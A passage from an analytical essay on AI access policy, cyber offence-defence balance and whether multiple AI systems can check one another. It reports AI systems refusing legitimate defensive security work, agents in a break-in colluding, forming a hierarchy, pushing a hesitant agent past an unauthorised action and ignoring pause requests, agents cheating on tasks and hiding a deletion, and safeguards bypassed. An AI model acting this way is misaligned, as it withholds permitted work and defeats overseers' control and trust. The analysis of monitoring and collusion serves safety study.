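These measures would let outsiders judge how far a developer's internal models are ahead of the ones it sells, which staged release does not. Kokotajlo estimates that his plan would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to studying the internal models. He admits that the same small group would still make the decisions, and that some bad actors would learn useful things sooner.

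One reader replied that this changes too little. If developers can make a superintelligence obey them, power belongs to whoever chooses its goals, no matter how many people are watching. The reader feared that telling the government would just give the president that power. This is a serious objection to relying on transparency alone. But people can oppose a seizure of power only if they know about it, and an employee's warning is more credible when thousands of scientists have seen the same model.

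In a crisis between states, openness might also avert a preventive attack by correcting a government's overestimate of its rival's AI. But if the rival's lead were real and growing quickly, publishing it could cause alarm. Kokotajlo's answer to this objection assumes that other states already know about the lead through their spies, which may be true of China but is less likely for smaller nuclear powers.

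A related essay, *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, proposes that states publish their methods for making AI safe but keep secret the methods that make it more capable. Rivals would then be less likely to lose control of their AI. Some training methods do both, and the proposal allows for sharing a small amount of capability when it can't be separated from safety.

### Who chooses the users?

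Each of these arrangements requires someone to decide who counts as a trustworthy defender, seller, shareholder or scientist. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added to Glasswing in June. They came from countries friendly to the United States, including Japan, Germany and India, according to press reports collected in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Anthropic later offered Mythos 5.1, at first only to American organisations, and it and the US government jointly review applicants for Specialized Access.

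Each decision may be reasonable on its own, since Anthropic does not want to give hostile states a tool for attacking power grids. Together, they let one company and one government influence which countries secure their networks first. A rival could see this much as nuclear powers see a missile shield, because the United States would be fixing its own weaknesses while the rival's remained. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention,* warns that Mythos requires both approval and "a hefty wallet", which widens the gap between rich and poor organisations.

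One reply is that repairs reach many more people than access does. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, security software on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker create a convincing fake of a bank's website. Once the developers repaired it, users in any country could install the update. This is a good reply for software that everyone shares, but those repairs don't protect a system that only an excluded country uses.

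Developers can also choose who gets access more fairly than by private invitation. Since October, security teams, infrastructure operators and open-source maintainers have been able to apply under published conditions, and Anthropic aims to answer requests for Defense Access within a few days. An independent body could also hear appeals. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes a similar authority to decide which methods states should publish, on the grounds that someone will make that judgement anyway. Competition also helps, because applicants can try another developer unless a single project trains every model.

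Staged release gives the chosen organisations only a temporary privilege in any particular ability, as its supporters can point out, because others will eventually be able to get that ability cheaply. But every new model starts a new buffer, so if developers keep choosing the same organisations, those will always be one step ahead. Developers could prevent this by widening each list on a fixed schedule, unless they could show that a delay was necessary.

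The size of the group matters too. A company could easily fill a list of 50 with organisations that depend on its goodwill, but it would find it much harder to choose 10,000 researchers who would all keep quiet about a serious fault.

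## Whether attackers or defenders gain more when both have the same AI

Staged release works only if defenders can use a head start to make later attacks fail. Supporters of wide access often expect defenders to gain more than attackers even if both get the same model on the same day. Whether they are right depends partly on how good the AI is, but more on how quickly defenders can act on what it finds.

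### Why better tools can help attackers first and defenders later

A technology's offence-defence balance can change as both sides put more into a conflict, though people often discuss it as fixed. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of ground invasions and cyberattacks (*How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, 2019), increasing investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

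Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a country that builds a wall along its border. Half a wall achieves little, because the enemy can go around it, so doubling its length makes it far more than twice as useful. France's fortifications, the Maginot Line, did not cover the Belgian border, and Germany took advantage of this in 1940. Cost seems to have been a significant reason for the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both countries had had twice the resources.

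Their software model concerns zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's developers do not. Suppose that a program has V flaws, that the attacker and the defender each find x of them at random, and that the defender repairs all the flaws it finds. The average number of zero-days that the attacker keeps is:

x(V − x) / V

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker is left with 9 that the defender has not repaired. If each side finds 50, the attacker is left with 25, the worst result for the defender. If each side finds 90, the number falls to 9 again. When both sides make little effort, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use almost everything it finds. When both make a great effort, the defender has already repaired nearly everything the attacker finds.

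Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together produce this pattern:

- A defender who fully covers a weak point can hold it.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every weak point.
- With less investment, the defender leaves gaps that the attacker can use.
- The attack achieves something if one gap is open, and fails if none is.

Missile defence probably cannot stop every missile. If the defender fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting, an attack with 10 missiles lands one hit on average. An attack with 100 lands ten, even though the defender also has ten times as many interceptors. The defender cannot simply keep adding interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. AI that made missiles and interceptors equally cheap would therefore help the attacker. This could reassure nuclear powers, since each would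 still be able to retaliate.

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, doubts that new technology usually shifts the balance much, because historical rates of death in war show no clear long-run trend. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. Nuclear weapons, for example, made it far easier to destroy a city, but fear of them may have prevented wars, so a steady death rate could hide a very large change in what an attacker can do.

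### A worked example

Suppose that a company's software has 100 flaws (V = 100) and that an attacker needs only one of them to break in. The attacker finds each flaw with probability a. The defender finds and repairs each flaw in time with probability d. If all these events are independent, the probability of a breach is:

1 − (1 − a(1 − d))^V

The formula has the same form as the one for many holders of a dangerous AI, with flaws in place of holders. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates for any real company.

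| Situation | Attacker finds each flaw (a) | Defender finds and repairs each flaw (d) | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have weak tools | 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| Both have good tools | 50% | 50% | Almost 100% |
| Both have excellent tools | 99.9% | 99.9% | 9.5% |
| Only the defender has excellent tools | 50% | 99.9% | About 5% |
| Both have excellent tools, but the defender repairs only 99% of what it finds | 99.9% | 98.9% | 67% |
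| Both have excellent tools, but the defender repairs only 90% of what it finds | 99.9% | 89.9% | Almost 100% |

When attackers and defenders have equally good tools, the company's risk of a breach is 9.5% if the tools are weak and the same if they are excellent, but a breach is almost certain if the tools are in between. If both sides always get new tools together, the company has to go through that middle period. If the company gets excellent tools early, it can skip that period. Its risk falls from 9.5% to about 5%, then returns to 9.5% when attackers catch up. Skipping the middle period therefore reduces the company's risk much more than the temporary drop to about 5% does.

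The last two rows show that a defender with a nearly perfect tool for finding flaws is still likely to suffer a breach if it leaves one in a hundred flaws unrepaired.

The example's most serious omission is the time it takes to repair a flaw. A defender needs days or months, and an attacker may strike at any point before the repair is in place. Programmers also add new flaws as they write new code. But attackers often have to combine several flaws, and a company that watches its network may catch an intruder who has used only the first.

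The assumption that attackers and defenders find flaws independently is also doubtful when both use the same AI, because they will tend to find the same ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that this overlap favours the defender. In the extreme case, the defender finds every flaw that the attacker finds, so the outcome depends on who acts first. Supporters of wide access can cite this finding, because a defender does not get this benefit against an attacker whose private model finds different flaws.

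### Finding flaws has outpaced repairing them

By 2026, AI had made flaws much easier to find. A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) tracks what happens to those that its models find in open-source software. The figures for 2 November were:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms checked | 6,376 |
| Candidates that those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
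| Flaws that Anthropic or the firms reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers repaired | 629 |

As far as Anthropic knew, maintainers had repaired about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Most of the models' candidate flaws had not reached the maintainers, because people have to check them first, even though the firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they examined.

Organisations can repair flaws much faster when they own the code. In May, Anthropic reported that customers had used its Claude Security tool to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It attributed this speed mainly to companies fixing their own code. At the time, serious open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had found took an average of two weeks to repair.

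A low rate of repair is less alarming if attackers use few of the flaws. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026 and 1,363 that attackers were known to have exploited (*Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*, The Straits Times, 2026). That is about 1.4%, although some attacks surely went unnoticed. A defender who repairs a few hundred flaws that attackers use may be safer than one who repairs thousands at random. But the share of flaws exploited could rise as AI makes it easier to turn a flaw into a working attack.

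### What attackers do with AI

In November, Google's security researchers described a tool that runs this kind of attack without human involvement. It watches popular web applications for security updates, compares the code before and after each one to find the flaw it fixed, and attacks websites that have not installed the update. The tool's operator seems to have targeted French media, entertainment and education websites. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on break-ins that Google's Mandiant unit investigated and on what Google sees on its own platforms.

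Publishing a repair has therefore become more dangerous for anyone slow to install it. An organisation that updates within hours benefits when a flaw is found, but one that waits a month may be worse off than if nobody had found it, because attackers now know where to look. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* quotes John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, as saying that attackers were mostly still using known, unrepaired flaws, but with "much greater speed and scale".

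Google's figures on zero-days fit this account. Zero-days rose only a little, from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026, before jumping to 22 in August, according to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*. The August figure could be the start of a change or just an unusual month. Disclosures of flaws and exploits for them nearly doubled between January and August. A model needs to study much less code to exploit a newly repaired flaw than to find an unknown one.

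AI also helps people who could not have carried out a complex attack before. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reports on a 13 November FBI alert about ARTEX, an open-source program built for security testing that directs AI models through the stages of a break-in. The FBI warned that criminals had used ARTEX since at least August, and that it lets people with little technical skill attack several targets at once. For now, such tools are fast but leave obvious traces, which makes them easier to detect.

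These findings cover only detected attacks, and Google sells AI tools for defence. The findings are good evidence that attackers use AI to save time and labour, but they do not show how many more attacks succeed as a result.

Access to the same AI may also widen the gap between strong defenders and weak ones. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result assumes that defenders invest in defence. Leading technology companies do, but a small hospital may have nobody to install updates, even if its staff use a frontier model every day. The hospital could then become less safe while Mozilla becomes safer.

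In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that they expected the targets to include hospitals and water treatment plants. They also predicted that attacks would become more frequent and more complicated as companies kept building models that can both attack and defend, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Several of these companies sell such models, so they help create the danger they warn about and also sell protection against it.

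### The cost of hurried repairs

A hasty update can do as much damage as an intruder, so responding to faster attacks with faster repairs carries its own risk. In mid-November, a series of outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency for electronic spying and code security. The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026).

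The NSA outage has the clearest connection with AI. In October, AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that some systems, including some at the NSA, had failed to restart after the resulting updates. The agency said only that the network had gone down during scheduled maintenance. Microsoft said that a hidden defect in a network fix, not AI, had caused its outage.

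Experts told Reuters that hurried patching was probably a major factor in the outages overall. The Straits Times reports that Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Emergency updates may now go into essential systems within hours, often without the usual tests. Organisations have to choose between installing an update that might fail and leaving open a flaw that attackers already understand.

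For armed forces, either choice could affect strategic stability. The NSA network that failed carries classified information. If a similar network went down during a confrontation with a nuclear rival, officials might not know for some hours whether the cause was a bad update or the start of an attack. In November, many people suspected an attack even though there was no such confrontation.

Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, expects two very difficult years before AI helps defenders get common flaws under control, according to HeadTopics' *AI Accelerates Tech Outages Amid Rapid Patching Pressures*. His forecast resembles the worked example, in which the middle period is the most dangerous. The two years are his guess, and small organisations could take much longer.

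### When safeguards stop the defender

The July break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case in which AI safeguards hindered a defender. Hugging Face's staff first tried to use hosted frontier models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own computers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this let them finish the analysis in hours instead of the usual days, without sending stolen passwords and other sensitive data outside the company.

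OpenAI (2026) confirmed that Hugging Face was already using open models for its investigation when OpenAI contacted it. Limits on customers would not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI's own models carried it out during internal testing with reduced safeguards.

The case shows the value of having a capable open-weight model ready. It is not a reason to publish the world's most powerful model, because GLM-5.2 was enough for the work. Vetted access could also have helped if Hugging Face had received approval beforehand, but OpenAI granted it only after the break-in. A model on the defender's own computers also works when the provider of a hosted model is offline or cannot legally serve the customer. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

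David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, made a similar complaint after the incident. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he wrote that the open-weight Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on. Sacks was arguing against limits on American models at the time, and 15 bugs are a small sample. But he was describing the same difficulty, which is that a request to repair a flaw can look very much like a request to exploit it.

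#### How well the safeguards stop attackers

When a provider makes its filters stricter to stop more attackers, it also refuses more defenders. In May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos Preview. Eighteen days later, it released Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards, which Amazon's researchers bypassed almost immediately. Anthropic then added a filter, but it targeted the technique the researchers had reported, so other techniques may still work.

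Criminals can also use someone else's account. NTN24 reports that Mandiant dealt with several break-ins in 2026 in which criminals ran AI models through a victim's cloud account. In some cases the charges passed $100,000 in a day, and in the worst they reached $1 million before anyone stopped the activity. Other criminals resell unauthorised access to powerful models. A thief who uses a stolen account still faces the provider's filters, but the activity appears to come from a trusted customer. If the victim has vetted access, the thief may also face fewer filters.

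The automated attack tool that Google found can use both hosted models and models on its operator's own computers. An attacker whose account is closed by a provider can therefore switch to an open-weight model, though usually a weaker one. Hosted safeguards still make attacks slower and more expensive, and providers' logs help investigators. The safeguards work best against people with little skill or patience, who are also the people AI would help most.

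### When the flaw is in the mathematics

Most software flaws are coding mistakes that programmers can correct. Cryptography, which keeps messages private and proves who sent them, can also fail because someone finds a way around the mathematics behind it. Correcting the code does not help in that case, so everyone who relies on the method has to replace it.

In July, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which prove that a message or website is authentic. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard meant to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. The AI model Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, with occasional guidance from a researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the work cost about $100,000.

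The attack cuts the expected work of breaking HAWK's smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long for the same security, which removes much of its appeal. No system in use depended on HAWK, so the discovery helped defenders with almost no harm.

Mythos also improved the best attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method. The attack works against only 7 of the full method's 10 rounds of scrambling. As with software flaws, checking the result took longer than finding it: the model found the attack in a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month verifying it.

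The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December are more serious because they affect cryptography that protects the internet today. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and that they saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the official American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

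The companies reported their findings to the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish the methods. They plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. If two of the richest technology companies need months, hospitals and small governments will probably need longer. Switching to the new cryptography also cannot protect messages that a spy has already recorded, because the spy can read them later if the old method becomes breakable.

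The NSA reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their research into cryptographic weaknesses. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the companies appear to be continuing. They argue that adversaries would make similar discoveries anyway, which is more believable because the two companies found weaknesses separately. A pause would make sense mainly if nobody else was close to such discoveries, and neither the NSA nor the companies can know that for certain.

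Wide release of a model that can find such cryptographic weaknesses would favour attackers until defenders replace the vulnerable algorithms, because an attacker needs to understand a weakness only once, while defenders have to change millions of systems. Wide release of the replacement algorithms does not give attackers this advantage. The post-quantum standards are public, so any government can adopt them without asking Anthropic or the NSA.

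The NSA spies on foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, and it learned of the weaknesses before other governments did. A rival state might fear that the United States could read or interfere with its military messages before the rival had time to change its systems. The public call to replace the old methods reduces that danger because it warns rivals and allies at the same time.

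The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), notes that the world was already moving from older cryptographic methods to post-quantum ones when AI became good at this work. Researchers can therefore use AI to test the new methods before most people depend on them. Green is optimistic, provided that AI does not break the new methods too.

### Biology, where repair is slowest

A software developer can send one repair to a billion devices overnight, but protecting a billion people from a new disease takes much longer. Scientists have to identify the disease, then design, test and manufacture a vaccine or treatment, and health workers have to give it to people. In January 2020, Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. AI that reduced the design time to an hour would have saved only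 a few days.

A head start with better AI may also be worth less in biology than in software. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that even a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a somewhat weaker one. If models eventually reach the limit of what AI can do in a field, responsible users will have no lead, and the outcome will depend on whether the field favours attack or defence.

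Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens for future work, but their conditions suggest why biology is difficult. A defender can hope to find nearly all the flaws in one program, but nobody could prepare a separate vaccine for every pathogen that someone might design. Defences such as clean indoor air, good masks and early detection are more promising because they work against many diseases, including new ones. They could in principle close most of the gaps, but only after builders, manufacturers and health services had put them in place in millions of buildings, and very little of that work depends on who has the best AI.

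The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. A single study is weak evidence for such an important judgement.

Attackers face practical obstacles too. A person who gets a good answer about a virus still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so a model's score on written questions is weak evidence of how many beginners could succeed with its help. AI could help beginners a great deal if they mostly fail because they lack knowledge, but it will help them less if they fail because of clumsy technique or contaminated samples, at least until it can guide them closely or control the equipment itself.

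The case for restriction holds even if few beginners would succeed. A software attack usually harms the organisations that failed to repair their software, but a contagious disease can spread from one failure to everyone else. Given that risk and how slowly defences are built, it is reasonable to restrict the few abilities that would help most with making a pathogen, even though the evidence on beginners is uncertain.

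### Which fields favour access and which favour restriction

Access to AI helps most when the people who learn of a software flaw can also fix it. A company that maintains its own software should have the best available tools for finding and repairing flaws, and it benefits from them even if attackers have them too. Open-source projects that depend on volunteers are harder cases, as are power and water systems that operators can rarely shut down for an update. Delaying attackers' access to the same abilities helps in these cases if someone pays for repairs in the meantime.

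In cryptography, the sensible policy is to restrict the attack while spreading the remedy. In biology, the restriction may have to last much longer, because nobody can say when society will be ready. Vetted researchers would still need the restricted AI abilities to develop vaccines and treatments. Most other uses of AI in medicine and biology do not help anyone make a pathogen and can stay widely available.

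General AI makes these different rules difficult to follow because one model has all of these abilities. The provider of a hosted model can treat each field separately, as Anthropic does when it lets anyone search for software flaws with Fable 5.1 but filters requests to exploit them. A developer that publishes the weights has to make one decision for every field, and the most dangerous field may determine it. A model that would be very good for small companies' security might have to stay closed because it could also help someone misuse a biological virus. Developers could publish much more if they could reliably remove the dangerous biological abilities before release and users could not cheaply train them back in.

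## Whether many AI systems check one another or fail together

Testing rarely finds every fault in an AI system, and supporters of broad access hope that other AI systems will catch the rest. If a supplier's AI agent invents invoices, the customer's agent can compare them with the deliveries. If one company's model writes code with hidden flaws, a competitor's model can review it. Nobody has to trust any single system as long as others can watch it and oppose it. If one developer is far ahead of everyone else, there might be no outside system capable of checking and opposing its AI.

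The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that several superintelligences are safer than one. In their example, each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a friendly ruler. If a large number survive, about a tenth will be on humanity's side, and people may keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also warn that people could become casualties of a long conflict between the superintelligences.

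The argument that many AI systems would check one another depends on each system turning out well or badly independently of the others. If each has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 independent systems does. If all 20 come from the same training method, which works for all of them or for none, the chance is still 10%.

### Drexler's case against collusion

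Even very different systems would be useless as monitors if they covered up for each other. Drexler argues that people can easily prevent this, as part of his wider case for AI services with limited tasks. He considers AI systems that answer questions with superhuman skill but might be deceptive, and lists the conditions under which they could deceive people together.

| | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
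|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Few systems take part | Many systems take part |
| Defectors | Partial collusion is enough | One honest system can spoil the plan |
| Similarity | The systems share a history and goals | Their histories differ and their goals conflict |
| Repetition | They deal with each other repeatedly and see what the others do | Each decision stands alone and most actions are hidden |
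| Knowledge | They all know these circumstances | Each knows little beyond its own task |

He thinks good engineering already favours the right-hand column. A firm that wants a bridge design would ask several systems for proposals and several others for criticism, give each only the information it needs, and start every new problem with a fresh copy that remembers nothing. A critic whose only task is to find faults in one design gains nothing by keeping quiet. Deceptive systems would have to win over every critic, including critics they knew nothing about. Under these conditions, adding systems that nobody fully trusts can make the arrangement more trustworthy.

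Letting any critic block a design has a drawback that Drexler does not discuss. If each of ten critics wrongly objects to 5% of sound designs, and their mistakes are independent, about 40% of sound designs will meet at least one objection. People would have to investigate all of these, and busy people learn to ignore alarms. A majority vote would produce fewer false alarms, but then only six of the ten critics, rather than all ten, would have to collude to approve an unsound design.

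### A swarm of near-identical agents

The July break-in at Hugging Face accidentally tested some of these conditions. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a very hard security test and intended them to work separately. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them found each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and formed a hierarchy. About 700 joined the attack.

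Large numbers did not prevent collusion here. Nearly every other factor on Drexler's list favoured collusion, judging by OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A single internal model drove most of the activity, the agents had similar tasks, and they could read each other's messages. One agent's refusal could not stop the others. In one case an agent recognised that an action was unauthorised and paused, but another agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. Starting afresh did not isolate the agents either, because some left notes as a form of memory and other agents found them.

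OpenAI believes that this behaviour grew out of training in which agents are supposed to work as a team. If so, training agents to cooperate may also make them poor monitors of one another. The incident is much weaker evidence about the arrangement Drexler recommends, in which models from rival companies are told to criticise each other.

Human checks failed too. A team at OpenAI had noticed some of the messages in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in July did not grasp the messages' significance. An alert from OpenAI's security monitoring led to the full investigation on 19 July, more than two months after the first message.

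### Three checkers with one blind spot

AI systems can also fail together without colluding. Suppose three AI checkers examine a program and each misses 10% of its faults. If their misses are independent, only 0.1% of the faults get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose half of each checker's misses fall in a blind spot that all three share, perhaps because they learned from the same data. About 5% of the faults then get past all three, which is 50 times as many.

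If a share *s* of the faults lies in the common blind spot, and each checker independently misses any other fault with probability *q*, the share that all *n* checkers miss is:

s + (1 − s)qⁿ

Adding checkers reduces only the second term. In this example, *s* is 5% and *q* is about 5.3%.

| Checkers | Faults that all of them miss |
|---|---|
| One | 10% |
| Three, independent | 0.1% |
| Three that share a blind spot | 5% |
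| Ten that share the same blind spot | 5% |
| Three that share a blind spot, and one independent checker that misses 10% | 0.5% |
| Three that share a blind spot, and one independent checker that misses 30% | 1.5% |

Adding the independent checker in the last row helps more than adding seven more checkers like the others, even though it is three times worse than they are.

A million users of one hosted model have different intentions, so it makes sense to count them separately when considering deliberate misuse. But they all depend on the same model, so its errors affect them together. If an update leads the model to approve a certain kind of fraudulent payment, every business that uses it acquires the same weakness at once. If someone notices the error, the provider can also correct it for all of them within hours.

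### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to find out whether models from different companies really differ. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs.

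They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. This comparison may overstate the effect of similarity between models, since some applicants may suit none of the jobs. Still, an applicant whom one model underrates cannot count on the next firm's model to judge them independently.

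Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related, and took the majority view of 100 people as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. A standard formula turns the average correlation between the judges' errors, ρ, into the number of independent judges that *k* judges are worth:

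k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with a correlation (ρ) of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of their quality would almost never all be wrong. Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure, which is a reason to keep people among the checkers even if each of them is less accurate than a model.

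Kohli's panel included some fairly old models, but newer ones show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on judging which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, so the three combined were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

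Some of this agreement may be harmless. If the official answer to a test question is wrong, accurate models will all give the right answer and be marked as sharing an error. For models that are right more than 90% of the time, a few such questions could make up a noticeable part of their recorded errors.

Hossain and colleagues also found that small open-weight models made quite different mistakes from the frontier models. Adding five of them to a panel of six frontier models raised the panel's value from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. The share of correct majority decisions rose from 90.0% to 91.5% on general questions and from 67.3% to 71.3% on safety questions. On general questions, however, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 did better on their own, with 93.3%. Open-weight models can be useful checkers without being the best models, although this benefit may shrink as they catch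 up, especially if their developers train them on the frontier models' outputs.

How people combine the systems' answers also matters. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Using a different type of AI may not help much either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models shared errors with a second type of AI judge.

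An attacker can exploit shared weaknesses. In a 2025 competition to make 22 AI models break their rules, attacks that worked on the most secure models often worked on other companies' models too, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. A hidden instruction that misleads an agent might therefore also mislead the monitor that reads the agent's work.

Nearly all these studies use short questions with known answers, but nobody has measured how much monitors' errors overlap when watching an agent through a week of work.

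### Cheating rates differ widely between models

Models vary much more in how often they cheat than the studies of shared errors might suggest. The security company Gray Swan gave AI agents 25 ordinary tasks that each offered an improper shortcut. In one task, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using and did not report the deletion. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes the results, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds figures for Anthropic's and xAI's models.

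| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's own models differ almost as much as the whole field does, so a buyer can get a model that behaves differently without going to a second company, and going to one doesn't guarantee it. The ranking of the top models is uncertain. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives Claude Opus 5.5 a cheating rate of 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. A second test, from the Center for AI Safety, found higher rates, with 11% for Opus 5.5 and 78% for Grok (IT Brew, *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*). *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from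 the British government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability tests. Cheating rates differ between developers' models, but every model the institute tested cheated.

These differences can help models check one another if people use them. A company could have a model that seldom cheats review the work of one that often does, though a model that seldom cheats may not be good at catching cheating. No model is best at everything. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the most resistant to hidden instructions in the material they read, so a company might sensibly use one model to screen documents and another to review finished work.

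An agent with a low rate of cheating can still cheat often. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's advice that developers aim for "very close to 0%", because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. An agent that cheats 0.8% of the time has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities.

### Harm from systems that each work as intended

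A checker that examines one agent at a time can miss harm that comes from the way agents interact. Hammond and co-authors (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort these failures into three types according to what the agents are trying to achieve:

- **Miscoordination.** The agents have the same goal but choose actions that do not fit together. Two driverless cars that follow different countries' rules for letting an ambulance pass could block its way.
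- **Conflict.** The agents have different goals and end up with a result that is worse for all of them than a deal would have been. Agents for two farms might drain a shared well because neither can rely on the other to hold back.
- **Collusion.** The agents cooperate at someone else's expense. Pricing agents for two shops might learn that both earn more when neither cuts its prices.

A remedy for one type of failure can make another worse. If agents can talk freely, they will coordinate better but also find it easier to collude. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in showed both problems. They divided up the work of the attack, but they also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause.

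The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a slower and much larger failure in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). Companies hand more and more of their management to AI because automated firms are faster and cheaper, and firms that keep human managers lose business. The automated firms trade mostly with one another, and eventually nobody can follow what they are doing. Each firm's AI follows its instructions to keep producing and selling, until together the firms have used up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

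Shareholders need water too, and an AI that truly served them would warn them, so sceptics can fairly ask why they would let this happen. The owners may be unable to act on the warning if a company that slows down loses its customers to one that doesn't. Polluting industries have long had this problem, and governments have sometimes solved it with rules that bind every competitor. Critch's story is most plausible if automated firms change faster than the law can, or become so important that no government dares to restrain them. Concentration would remove some of the competitive pressure, since a company with no rivals could save the water without losing customers, although nobody could force it to.

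### Liability, identity and market rules

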